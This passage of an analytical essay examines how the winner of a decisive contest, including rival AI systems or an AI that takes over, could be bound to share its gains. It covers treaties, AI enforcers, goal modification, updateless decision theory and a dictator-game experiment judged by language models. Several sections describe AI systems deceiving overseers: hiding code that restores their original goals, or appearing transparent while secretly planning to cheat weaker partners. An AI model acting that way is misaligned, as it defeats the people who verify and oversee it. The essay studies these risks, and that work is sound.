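If the richer country gives the poorer one 15 units, the poorer country has 25 and would expect exactly 25 from a war, so it gains nothing by attacking. The richer country keeps 75 units, whereas it would have expected about 47 from the war. The peace holds without a promise from either country because the gift gives the poorer country more to lose and leaves less for it to capture.

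The gift must be larger when the countries are more unequal. If the poorer one starts with only 1 unit, the richer must give it 24 to prevent an attack. That would leave the richer country with 75, but it expects 81 from fighting, so it prefers war. Beviá and Corchón also find that no transfer keeps the peace when war is cheap enough.

In their model, neither country arms until one of them declares war. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo*, assume instead that each country decides simultaneously whether to arm and whether to attack. A country that expects peace has no reason to arm, which tempts its rival to build a small force and seize whatever it can. If two countries have 50 units each and an attacker can seize everything, each has a reason to attack unless the war would destroy at least half of the total. If half of each country's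 output is safe from seizure, and war destroys everything at the same rate, destroying a third is enough to remove that reason. Gifts can make peace possible between less equal countries, but only under conditions where two equal countries could have kept the peace without gifts.

Neither model includes a prize that exists only after the contest. No party can hand over such a prize in advance, but it can give away part of what would help it win. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to transfer or limit the sources of its new strength, because others might otherwise attack it. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let the other powers gain too, so that they had less reason to attack it. But this remedy replaces the treaty's conditional payment with a permanent change in the odds, and it works only if the parties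 can reliably transfer what makes them strong.

### Third parties and contracts

An outside party can enforce the treaty in the square-root example only if it can take 37.5 units from the winner after the outcome. Courts can do this to a person or a company, but not to a great power that has beaten its only rival.

Contracts about future wealth face legal obstacles even between private parties. Forethought points out that in most common-law jurisdictions people generally cannot sign away rights to income from a contract that does not exist yet. Escrow, in which a trustee holds assets until the parties meet agreed conditions, has a similar problem because the trustee cannot hold wealth that nobody owns yet.

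The rivals could still get much of the benefit of sharing by depositing what they already own. In the square-root example, each rival is sure of 25 units. If both placed those units with a trustee before the contest, and the trustee gave both deposits to the loser, the winner would end up with 75 units and the loser with 50. Before the outcome, each would expect a utility of about 7.87, a level that captures nine tenths of the gain from an equal split. The trustee would not have to seize anything from the winner, but it would have to keep the deposits out of the winner's reach. The result also depends on the example's modest stakes, because the deposits would be tiny compared with a prize thousands of times larger than what the rivals own today.

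In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a similar contract for AI companies, called the Windfall Clause. A company that signed would promise to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large relative to world economic output. As in a sharing treaty, the promise costs little when the company makes it, because such profits are unlikely. But the money would go to humanity in general, so the clause does not specifically insure the company's rivals or depend on their making the same promise. The clause would be weakest after the windfall, when the company could afford long litigation and might move its profits to a business that had never signed or to a country whose courts it could influence.

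OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a promise by the losing side. If another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Keeping this promise could save the resources both sides would spend on the last part of the race, and it does not depend on the winner's generosity, because the winner owes nothing. However, the charter leaves the details to later agreements and names no outside judge of whether a rival is close enough or careful enough to qualify, so a rival would find it hard to show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

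### Machines that enforce the terms

States have no court above them, so Forethought looks for ways advanced AI could help them bind themselves. Its simplest proposal is balanced growth, in which two powers agree to expand at the same pace and to retaliate whenever one gets ahead. This turns a single decisive contest into a long series of small ones. Sharing can then survive for the same reason as in a repeated contest, as long as both powers are patient and no single violation is decisive.

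Each power must be able to check the other's resources and capabilities, including hidden ones. The SALT and START nuclear treaties relied on satellites and inspections for this. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable to retaliation. Forethought worries that a power could secretly develop a decisive technology, and that inspectors would be unlikely to find it in time. Balanced growth could also fail slowly. Leventoğlu and Slantchev describe how a rising state can extract one small concession after another, none worth a war, until its rival has lost most of what it had.

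The powers could instead agree on terms for a limited period, such as 20 years, and negotiate again near its end. They would need to trust each other for less time, and a side that does not yet know what the resources are worth to it would be protected. Forethought compares this to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years. But if one power is much stronger when the period ends, the new terms will favour it, and the other will have lost most of its insurance. Because both powers can foresee this, they may start racing for a better position before the old terms expire.

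To resist the temptation to forgive a violation, each power could give an AI system control over its response and design the system to retaliate automatically, even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack after an enemy had destroyed the country's leadership, but expects AI to allow a measured response to a small violation. A rival can rely on the threat only after verifying that the system will act and that its owner cannot switch it off. In a sharing treaty, the system must also survive its owner's defeat, because it has to punish a winner that refuses to pay.

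A power could also install a device that destroys some of its own resources if it breaks the terms. In the square-root example, a device that was certain to work would have to destroy at least 37.5 of the winner's 100 units, which is the amount the winner would save by not paying. If the device had an even chance of working, it would have to destroy about 66 units. If it had less than about a 21 per cent chance of working, even the threat of destroying everything would not deter the winner from breaking the terms.

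The rival therefore needs to know the device's size and reliability. It must inspect the software that decides whether the winner has paid, the machinery that does the damage, and anything that could disconnect the two. It also has to predict whether the device will still work after the winner gains new technology, which may be the hardest part. A device that is too sensitive is also dangerous, because a false alarm could destroy resources that both sides wanted to share.

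If the parties build the enforcer jointly, neither has to inspect a machine that its rival designed. The United States and China could, for example, create a military force controlled by AI systems that are bound to uphold the agreement. In the past, any body strong enough to police great powers would have been worth capturing. Forethought suggests that a jointly designed AI enforcer might resist capture, because the parties could make its goals tamper-proof and easy to verify. Each party would still have to check that the other had not hidden a flaw in the design or kept a force that could defeat the enforcer.

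A jointly designed successor, as in a values handshake, requires much the same checks. Each parent must inspect the successor's goals and confirm that the other has handed over its resources. Merging in stages limits the damage from a mistake. The members of what became the European Union combined trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currencies over several decades, partly to make war between them less thinkable. Forethought imagines rival powers combining functions in a similar way and gradually becoming more dependent on each other. Goldstein and Salib have proposed that the powers develop frontier AI together, which would remove the main thing they might otherwise race for.

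### Changing what the winner wants

All these devices restrain a winner that would rather keep everything. An artificial agent might instead be able to change its goals so that it wants to pay. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, explore when it would do so. Agents normally protect their goals because they judge any change by the goals they already have. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would judge a switch to wanting thumbtacks by how many paperclips resulted. An agent might still change its goals if other agents would treat it better afterwards. It must care how they treat it, they must be able to observe its goals at least in part, and the change must look worthwhile by its original goals.

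The square-root example meets the last condition. Before the contest, A could give itself a utility penalty of more than 2.09 for breaking the treaty. If A won, paying B would then best serve its new goals. If B made the same change, A would expect 7.91 by its original goals instead of 7.5. Like the promise, the penalty should apply only if B has made a matching one.

B must verify both what A wants now and what it will want after winning. Miller and colleagues suggest that agents could show each other their code, rewrite it to make their goals easier to read, or submit it to a program that reveals only their goals. But an agent would best serve its original goals by only appearing to change. It might hide code that would later restore those goals, without the changed agent knowing the code was there. In one of their scenarios, a paperclip maximiser that has changed its goals searches its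 own memory for such code, because its earlier self might have planted some and erased the evidence.

Even a sincere change of goals may not last. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that both adopt an equal mixture of the two goals. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. The extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips under their mixed goals, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up opposed to paperclips. An agent could prevent this by refusing any further change that would be worse by its earlier goals. Its partners might then trust it less, because anything that protects the old goals could also make it easier to abandon the new ones.

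The ability to rewrite goals also makes ordinary reputation a weaker deterrent to cheating. An agent could break a promise in public and then visibly make itself trustworthy again. But an agent that could easily make itself honest and chooses not to gives others a reason to suspect it.

When many agents compete to survive, each may gain an advantage by making itself slightly more attractive as an ally than its rivals. Miller and colleagues expect such agents to eventually give up almost all their original goals, although they would all do better if they agreed on a limit. A treaty could prevent this by requiring every signatory to change its goals by the same fixed amount, but some might secretly show a favoured partner a larger change.

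These pressures apply only to agents that need others to trust them. Miller and colleagues conclude that an agent far more powerful than any other around it has no such reason to change its goals. So a rival that expects to reach that position quickly has little reason to bind itself this way, and its victory is the one the others have most reason to fear.

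## Whether a winner would pay with nothing to bind it

Suppose A has won the square-root contest and no device, court or later contest can make it pay. Keeping its promise of an equal split would lower its utility from 10 to about 7.91 and bring it nothing in return. If its goals are the same as before the contest, whether it pays depends on how it makes decisions.

Under causal decision theory, an agent compares acts by what they would cause. Nothing A does now can change how B behaved before the contest, so A compares 7.91 from paying with 10 from keeping the prize, and keeps it. Both A and B could have worked this out in advance.

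### The hitchhiker and the mugging

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to town for $100, which the traveller can pay only from a cash machine on arrival. The driver takes only people who seem likely to pay, and judges this correctly nine times in ten. If the traveller values survival at $1 million, one who would pay gains about $900,000 on average, and one who would not pay gains $100,000.

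At the cash machine, however, the traveller is already safe and gains nothing by paying the $100. A causal reasoner keeps the money, which is why the driver usually leaves causal reasoners in the desert. An agent following evidential decision theory picks the act that would be the best news about the world. It also keeps the money, because it already knows that the driver stopped, so paying would not be good news.

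An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning how things turned out. Before the ride, a policy of paying was worth about $800,000 more than a policy of refusing, so the agent pays. Gauthier defended a similar conclusion by appealing to the agent's disposition, but an updateless agent needs no separate disposition because it already chooses a policy.

The hitchhiker has already had the ride when the time comes to pay. A treaty's winner may also have benefited already, if its promise led the rival to fight less hard, but the insurance part of the treaty has given it nothing. A second problem, counterfactual mugging, is closer to the insurance case. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails.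 The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After the toss, paying simply costs $100. The updateless agent pays, and the causal and evidential agents refuse. The winner of the square-root contest is in the same position, with smaller stakes. Paying lowers its utility by 2.09. If it had lost, an equal split would have raised its utility from 5 to 7.91, a gain of 2.91. But it would perhaps have received that split only if it was the kind of agent that would have paid if it had won.

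### How far the rival's choice must depend on the winner's

The phrase "only if" is essential in both problems. If the driver gave everyone a lift, an updateless traveller would accept it and keep the $100.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, based an argument on this condition in 2022. He was answering people who expected a very capable AI to leave humanity a few stars because it would reason in an updateless or similar way. He calls this family of theories logical decision theory. Its agents ask what would follow if their own reasoning reached a different conclusion, including what others would then have predicted about them. Soares points out that such agents don't value cooperation for its own sake. They defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's move does not depend on theirs.

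The condition can be made exact. Let L be what paying costs the winner in utility, and G what the same payment would have gained it if it had lost. Let d be the increase in the rival's probability of paying that results from the agent's being one that would pay. At even odds, an updateless agent should pay when

d × G > L, or d > L/G

| Treaty | Cost to a winner (L) | Gain to a loser (G) | Dependence needed (d) |
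|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility, equal split | 2.09 | 2.91 | 72 points |
| Square-root utility, transfer of 10 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 56 points |
| Two powers with logarithmic utility, equal split | 0.30 | 3.70 | 8 points |
| Linear utility, any transfer | equal to G | equal to L | more than 100 points |

These percentages resemble the earlier ones for how likely B had to be to pay, but the requirement is stricter. Suppose that B would pay with 90 per cent probability if A would, and 60 per cent if A would not. B is very likely to pay a paying A, but A's policy changes that probability by only 30 percentage points. A policy of paying gives A an expected utility of about 7.76, while a policy of keeping everything gives it 8.37, so an updateless A keeps the prize. A rival that wants A to pay should be less generous towards agents that would not pay, which is what a conditional promise achieves.

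Two linear maximisers that value the resources equally gain nothing from insurance, so no degree of dependence makes the payment worthwhile. But when the stakes are very high and returns diminish quickly, even a rather poor predictor is enough to make it worthwhile. In the two-power example, an updateless winner would have a reason to pay if its rival could tell payers from non-payers 55 per cent of the time and paid only those it took for payers.

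Soares allows that an agent may sometimes cooperate with the rock if most of the opponents it expects to meet would punish it for exploiting rocks. A loser with no power of its own could therefore benefit if other agents are watching how the winner treats it.

### Evidence about winners elsewhere

Once an evidential agent knows it has won, what its rival would have done had it won gives the agent no reason to pay. It might still pay if other contests were going on elsewhere. Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that a very large universe probably contains many agents that reason alike but have different goals, too far apart to affect each other. If one of them decides to promote the others' goals, that is evidence that the others, facing the same choice, decide to do the same.

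Suppose that many contests have taken place in distant regions, and that paperclip maximisers won half of them and thumbtack maximisers won the other half. A payment costs the winner's goal c and benefits the loser's goal b, and each agent cares about its product everywhere. A paperclip winner thinks that if it pays, the probability of paying is higher by r for each of N thumbtack winners. But the same evidence applies to N other paperclip winners, whose payments cost paperclips. The expected change in paperclips is

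Nrb − Nrc − c

This is positive when b/c is greater than 1 + 1/(Nr). If the correlation r is only one percentage point, ten counterparts on each side are too few for most treaties, because the benefit b would have to be more than 11 times the cost c. With 100 on each side, b must be more than twice c, and with 1,000 it must be more than 10 per cent larger. Weak correlation can therefore be enough if there are many agents. But if b is no larger than c, adding agents doesn't help, so the parties still need gains from trade, as when one side has more use for planets and the other for stars.

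The winner must also care about what happens in distant regions. A winner that wants to hold resources itself, or wants paperclips only within its own reach, gains nothing when another winner shares. It must also be right in thinking that the other winners reason as it does. A winner that has just noticed an argument for keeping the prize may suspect that similar winners have noticed it too, in which case its choice is still evidence about theirs. It may instead think its circumstances are unusual. There is no agreed way to measure r between two minds with different designs.

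Johannes Treutlein modelled this kind of cooperation in 2023 as a bargaining problem in which agents are unsure of each other's goals and circumstances. In his examples, the gains shrink as an agent becomes less confident that a suitable partner exists. The partners must also settle on the same compromise without talking, which makes choosing shares even harder.

### A hidden exception for weak partners

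Soares's other argument applies when the partners cannot check whether the winner would keep its promise. In his example, a human offers to release a paperclip maximiser from a locked box in return for half the universe. The human cannot fully read the machine's mind but thinks it has an even chance of keeping the bargain. That works out to a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than what the next AI might offer, so the human releases it. But the human would also have released a machine that intended to cheat, as long as it looked the same. Because its release did not depend on whether it would keep the bargain, the machine can cheat and get twice as many paperclips.

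Soares agrees that the machine has an incentive to make itself readable, since an honest machine that could prove its honesty would benefit, but he thinks it has a stronger incentive to appear readable while planning to cheat. It could keep a few parts of its mind too obscure for humans to understand. A more capable partner could read those parts and find, for instance, a password that proves the partner can see what the machine will do. The machine would then cooperate with anyone who knew the password and cheat everyone else, so it could still trade with its equals while taking everything from weaker parties.

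The agent could lose some of that trade if capable partners refused to deal with anyone who made such an exception. In the square-root example, an agent that is trusted and never pays has an expected utility of about 8.95, against 7.91 for an honest signatory and 7.5 without a treaty. Compared with an honest signatory, an agent with the exception therefore gains 1.05 from each weak partner and loses 0.41 for each capable partner that refuses to deal with it. Even if every capable partner refuses, the exception is worthwhile when more than about 28 per cent of partners are too weak to detect it. Soares doubts that many would object on principle, because he sees no particular virtue in cooperating with a partner that cooperates whatever one does.

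The calculation assumes that weak partners trust what they cannot check. If they refuse instead, the exception gains nothing, but an honest agent they cannot read also loses the treaty. Soares's conclusion that blind trust earns nothing is well supported here. A weak party might still be able to join a treaty if someone more capable did the checking for it.

He adds that people who understood a machine well enough to verify such a bargain could probably build one that did what they wanted without a bargain. This is a good reason for humans not to rely on deals with an AI they cannot control, but it applies much less to deals between two AIs that already exist, since neither can redesign the other.

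### Insurance between worlds

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi proposes a trade that avoids the hidden exception. Suppose humans win control of the future in some possible worlds, and an AI with goals nobody intended wins in others. Where humans win, their far more capable successors run simulations to find out what such an AI would have done after winning. If it would have left people alive and free on Earth, the successors give it ten planets. They can read every part of a young AI's mind, so an exception designed to fool present-day humans would not fool them.

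Under the deal, the AI gives up one planet in worlds where it wins and gains ten in worlds where humans win. An AI that values planets equally and cares about both sets of worlds should accept if humans win in more than one world in 11. The humans could offer more planets if their chances were worse. Matolcsi accepts that the trade is bad for a person who simply wants as much wellbeing as possible, since that person gives up ten planets to save one. The trade appeals to people who would give up a great deal to keep their families alive and care much less about distant planets.

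One early objection was that the humans would not know whom to pay, since the AI that won in another world might want paperclips, gold obelisks or anything else. Matolcsi answered that they could choose at random, in proportion to how often each kind of AI wins. With 100 equally common kinds, each is a hundredth as likely to be paid as a single kind would be, but it also wins only a hundredth as often, so the exchange rate stays the same. Soares first rejected this, but conceded it in the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, after Matolcsi had proposed a bet and while the two were drafting claims for judges to decide. He also accepted that the share of distant civilisations that would pay out of obligation was not vanishingly small, though he still expected their whims to matter a good deal.

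#### What the simulations add

Matolcsi wanted many simulations partly because the AI that wins might be a causal reasoner. Such an AI would ignore what humans do in other possible worlds, but it might suspect that its victory is simulated, in which case sparing people could directly cause a reward. At the same exchange rate, it should spare them if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is above about 9 per cent.

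Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that an AI that really wins can run simulations too. It can fill them with young AIs that lose nothing by pursuing their own goals, and if it wins more often than humans do, it has more resources to spend on them. He thought the loser's share would stay roughly in proportion to its chance of winning, however many simulations anyone ran. Soares similarly said that an AI that cares about the outside world rather than its own experiences should compare how much it gains in each world and ignore the number of copies. Matolcsi agreed that an updateless maximiser does not need the simulations to be numerous. They may help with less careful reasoners, but they do not increase what humans can offer.

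#### Who can afford to pay

An AI that leaves Earth habitable would probably give up much more than one planet. It cannot turn the whole planet into a factory, so it may begin expanding later. Matolcsi's essay cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord which implies that about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies become unreachable each year. Allowing for expanding rival civilisations, Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million.

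Ryan Greenblatt, who defended a version of the trade in the comments, gave a deliberately cautious estimate of what evolved species could offer. If they controlled 1 per cent of everything and used a millionth of that share to rescue others, their offer would also come to one part in 100 million. That is 50 times the lower estimate of the delay but only about equal to the higher one, and another bidder might offer the AI more. All these figures are guesses, so they show only that the offer is not obviously too small.

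Soares had a more basic doubt about whether enough human winners exist. He put it in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A 20 per cent chance of winning need not mean that humans win in 20 per cent of the branches that start from today, because the outcome may already be nearly settled and the 20 per cent may only describe our ignorance of it. If 75 even-odds events would all have to turn out differently for the losers to have won, there is about one surviving branch for every 4 × 10²² lost ones, so the survivors could hardly buy the losers a single star even if they gave away everything they owned.

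Matolcsi replied that the relevant winners need not have split off so recently, since a human civilisation that took a different path 200 years ago could also pay. Soares agreed that earlier splits leave more survivors, but argued that those survivors also have far more lost civilisations to rescue and less reason to choose ours. The answer therefore depends heavily on when one starts counting, and neither side had a principled way to choose that point.

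#### The smoker in the insurance pool

Greenblatt then extended the trade into mutual insurance. In his simplest example, three planets each have an independent 50 per cent chance of losing control to an AI. Each population would give up to a thousandth of its future resources to avoid dying. They agree that any planet that keeps control will give some of its resources to the AIs that won elsewhere, in return for sparing the inhabitants there. The agreement raises each population's chance of surviving from 50 to 87.5 per cent, because all three survive unless all three planets lose control.

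Soares answered that this works only if nobody can find out more about the risks. Planets that think a little longer may discover that they are much more competent than the others, and will then want to leave. He wrote that people do not form a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. The smoker can say that everyone would have joined before checking for tumours, but the others can correctly reply that they do not smoke. Someone might still help the smoker out of charity.

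Greenblatt replied that a ten-year-old who has not started smoking would want to join. Suppose each planet puts its chance of losing control at 50 per cent, but could discover by thinking for a while that the chance is either almost zero or almost 100 per cent. Every planet would prefer to sign before finding out. He compared this to a counterfactual mugging in which the coin is a distant digit of π. The digit was always fixed and anyone could look it up, but an updateless agent that did not know it when the offer was made would still pay.

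This is a strong reply to the smoker analogy on its own terms, because an agent that stops insuring others once it learns that it is safe is doing exactly what updateless reasoning was meant to prevent. Soares then answered that accepting such an offer means deciding without using a certain fact, so an agent should accept only if the offer is worth more than the fact. An agent loses almost nothing by ignoring a digit of π, but if it ignores its own competence, it may also ignore the reasoning that would reveal a better deal, and Soares compared this to a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the small print. A better deal for competent civilisations might be, for example, to insure against an AI that a few rogues of their own could release.

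James Faville, another participant, pointed out that the AI a successful civilisation builds would make the trade, not the civilisation's founders. That AI would reason well whether its makers had been skilful or lucky. It could set aside how hard the problem had been without impairing its reasoning, much as it could set aside a digit of π. If he is right, Soares's small-print objection applies mainly to people today rather than to the agents that would pay.

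The planets may also all fail together. If controlling AI is beyond civilisations like ours, a pool of them is little safer than one alone. In Greenblatt's example, if the three planets all survive or all fail together four times in five and are otherwise independent, insurance raises the chance of survival only from 50 to 57.5 per cent. Greenblatt thought that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than one civilisation in a thousand would keep control, and that these could pay for all the rest. Soares still expected other influences on what the AI did, including the charity of aliens, to outweigh the insurance. Greenblatt's self-described wild guess was that, if kindness alone did not already save people, insurance had about a 35 per cent chance of mattering on his own view of the risks, and 20 per cent on Soares's.

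Competent parties have a reason to insure others, despite the objection that they don't, if they reason from a time when they really did not know who would succeed and if their failures are not too closely linked. The failures of two rivals for the same prize are not linked in this way, because one wins exactly when the other loses. But the rivals may never have been uncertain about who would win if one was always ahead.

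#### Predicting in both directions

The trade also works only if each side's payment depends on the other's. A mature civilisation may be able to work out what a young AI did and why, but it is much less clear that a young AI can work out what a mature civilisation would do. Greenblatt noted that the AI gives up the most by sparing people during and just after its takeover, before it has become a good predictor. If its early decisions cannot depend on whether humans would pay, humans have no reason to pay for them. He thought a binding promise by humanity might solve this problem if it was specific enough.

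Matolcsi also suggested that if people today decide to pay if they win, their decision is evidence that other civilisations would pay too, so our decision would be partly responsible for saving us. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter rescue someone and says, "I would do that too if I were strong." The child and the firefighter may reason similarly, but the child deserves almost none of the credit. The comparison also applies to correlated cooperation in general, because an intention that requires no sacrifice to form is weak evidence of how an agent will act once it holds the prize.

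### Reasoning from before the outcome

Every argument above for payment relies on the winner giving weight to a situation it knows it is not in. Matolcsi acknowledges that this may be hard. He is afraid now that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a few planets to prevent it seems an obvious bargain. A million years after a safe outcome, he might no longer see why he should give up ten planets, and he wants his present self to be able to insist that he does.

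Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, commented on Matolcsi's essay that people today have no way to bind their successors. He gave the example of a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, but would ignore the vow as an adult. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of the fortune that way. Dai was unconvinced, arguing that such a tiny fraction seems trivial to people now because money has rapidly diminishing value to them, but successors with linear goals would value every unit of wealth equally.

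Greenblatt thought a commitment was mostly unnecessary, because successors who reasoned in an updateless way would pay without one. Anthony DiGiovanni, who also works on fallbacks for failed bargains, argued that they have no good reason to think this way. He cares only about the real world, so once he knows which world that is, paying for the sake of one that never existed serves nothing he cares about. The usual defence of updateless reasoning is that a rational agent's choices should fit together over time, so that it carries out the plan it would have made earlier. DiGiovanni sees no independent reason to accept this requirement.

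Dai found the alternative puzzling. If only one world matters, the later self knows strictly more about it than the earlier self did, so it seems strange that the earlier self should want to overrule the later one. DiGiovanni did not find this strange, because the two selves are in different positions and so have different incentives. Before the driver decides, the hitchhiker benefits from being someone who will pay, but at the cash machine the hitchhiker benefits from not paying.

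Dai nevertheless said that he no longer fully endorsed updateless decision theory. He still thought it better than any other specific theory he knew, but it had many open problems and he thought it might be replaced. He was more strongly opposed to building it into AI systems, which might then keep it permanently. Since the theory's most prominent advocate does not regard its central recommendation as settled, a rival in a sharing treaty cannot assume that every sufficiently intelligent winner will arrive at it.

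DiGiovanni's objection is about what a winner ought to do, but a rival needs to know what the winner will do. Both he and Dai accept that an agent benefits from being a payer while others are still deciding how to treat it. A causal reasoner that sees this before the contest has a reason to turn itself into an agent that will pay, provided the rival examines it after the change. If the rival has already decided from older evidence, the change cannot affect that decision, so a causal reasoner will not change itself.

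Even an updateless agent must reason from some moment, and the theory does not specify which. Suppose A and B reason so alike that each would pay exactly when the other would. In the square-root example, an equal split is worthwhile for A only if its chance of winning was below about 58 per cent at the moment it reasons from. So A pays if it reasons from the day when the odds were even, but keeps the 37.5 units if it reasons from a later day, when it was already a 60 per cent favourite. An agent that reasons from early enough may not yet know what its own goals will be, and would then have a reason to share with almost anyone.

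The hardest case is a winner that never thought about the treaty until it had won. If it reasons causally, it gains nothing by joining. If it reasons evidentially, it should join only for the sake of other contests whose outcomes it doesn't yet know. If it is updateless, it may consider what it would have agreed to before the contest, but the answer matters only if some rival's policy depended on it. A rival could have predicted the answer without a published promise, as 9-tsiak tried to do. If no rival did, or if each would have shared regardless, the winner keeps the whole prize under all three decision theories.

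## Guarding the norm against cheats and threats

A winner that has never thought about the treaty gains nothing by joining it, so the practice depends on agents that sign early and on there being enough of them. Suppose that the agents in a large population meet in random pairs to fight the raffle contest for a prize of 100, and that winners keep their promises. Two conditional sharers who meet get 50 each. A conditional sharer that meets a silent agent gets 25, and so does the silent agent. If publishing a promise costs k units and a fraction x of the population has published one, a signatory expects

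50x + 25(1 − x) − k = 25 + 25x − k

In this population a silent agent always gets 25, so signing is better once x is above k/25. The practice spreads once more than 4 per cent of agents follow it if publishing costs 1 unit, or more than 20 per cent if it costs 5. Below that threshold, signatories earn less than silent agents and their numbers shrink. As with Gauthier's constrained maximisers, the practice can still spread from a small group if its members mostly meet each other.

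### How unconditional sharers weaken the norm

Once everyone shares, an unconditional sharer does as well as a conditional one, since both get 50 from every contest. The number of unconditional sharers can therefore rise by chance. This is harmless until a silent agent arrives. It gets 62.5 from each unconditional sharer it meets and 25 from each conditional one, so it earns more than 50 on average if over two thirds of the population share unconditionally.

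As silent agents multiply, unconditional sharers suffer most, because they get only 12.5 from each silent rival. If publishing and checking are free, the conditional sharers eventually recover, provided some are left. They start to outdo the silent agents when there is at least one conditional sharer for every two unconditional sharers.

This recovery can fail if checking rivals' promises lowers an agent's payoff even slightly. Suppose that checking reduces a conditional sharer's payoff by 1 unit per contest, and that unconditional sharers don't check. Conditional sharers then earn more than unconditional sharers only while silent agents make up more than 8 per cent of the population. If 8 per cent are silent, 33 per cent share conditionally and 59 per cent share unconditionally, all three types earn 47. But this mix is unstable. In the standard model of imitation, where a strategy grows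 in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, the population swings more and more widely around the mix until everyone is silent.

A practice can resist newcomers if it is what biologists call an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that any different strategy does worse while it is rare. The newcomer must earn less against the established strategy than the established strategy earns against itself. If those two payoffs are equal, the established strategy must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against its own kind.

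The plain conditional promise fails this test because unconditional sharers do equally well on both counts. Staying silent passes whenever publishing costs anything. The program that shares only with exact copies of itself also passes, because its copies get 50 from each other and any other program gets at most 25 from them. This holds for every such program, whatever its wording, so a population could settle on any of them.

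Occasional mistakes can make the ordinary conditional promise stable too. Without mistakes, a population of conditional sharers contains no silent agents, so it never matters how its members would treat one. In the raffle contest, if 4 per cent of agents accidentally fail to publish and keep what they win, an unconditional sharer loses half a unit per contest on average, so conditional sharers keep their advantage as long as checking costs less than that.

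### Nine strategies in an open contest

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tested different versions of the conditional promise against each other. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division, much like the loser of a decisive contest. Each of Glass's nine strategies was a short public text in ordinary English. For each pairing, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and applied the dictator's to decide whether to split an endowment of 60 equally or take it all. Each strategy played both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

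A player's utility from an amount v was the natural logarithm of 1 + v. The dictator's utility was 4.11 if it took everything and 3.43 if it shared, so it lost 0.68 by sharing. The recipient gained 3.43, so receiving a share once made up for sharing about five times.

| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Shares given | Shares received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
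| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators, except those who also share with takers | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Anyone who follows a norm of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Anyone who seems cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Anyone whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
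| Intelligence | Anyone whose decision depends on the recipient in a non-trivial way | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Generous came second to last because Selfish and three of the conditional strategies took everything from it. For each of the bottom six strategies, but none of the top three, another strategy in the pool did at least as well against every opponent and better against some.

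Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both take from Selfish, but they treat Generous, which shares unconditionally, differently. The coalition takes from unconditional sharers because they reward takers. Glass proves that, in a group of conditional cooperators that share with one another, a single member that takes from unconditional sharers leaves an unconditional sharer at least 3.43 behind every member, which stops unconditional sharers from drifting in. Chivalry protects unconditional sharers by taking from anyone who would exploit them. An exploiter gains 0.68 from each unconditional sharer and loses 3.43 for each protector that refuses to share with it, so it comes out ahead only if unconditional sharers outnumber protectors by more than about five to one.

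As a result, the two strategies take from each other, although both are meant to reward cooperation. Groups writing a sharing treaty would face the same choice, and two groups that chose differently could treat each other as cheats. The coalition's rule is also harsh. In the raffle contest, an unconditional sharer facing such an enforcer would get 12.5, half of what it would get if nobody had promised anything.

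Glass had two other models repeat the 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78, and all the disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a text counted as rewarding takers. The results therefore depend little on which of these models is the judge, though they may depend more on the judge being neutral. When two copies of Mirror meet, their texts would allow them both to share or both to take. Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing because it considered reciprocal strategies cooperative. A winner interpreting its own promise would have a reason to choose taking.

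Glass then modelled a population in which better-paid strategies become more common. With strong selection and equal starting numbers, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each ended up with a third of the population, and unconditional sharers died out. About 80 per cent of 2,000 random starting mixes led to this result. The rest led to a population in which Mirror and Chivalry together made up about half and unconditional sharers made up 17 per cent. Almost everyone shared in both populations, and total welfare differed by 0.3 per cent.

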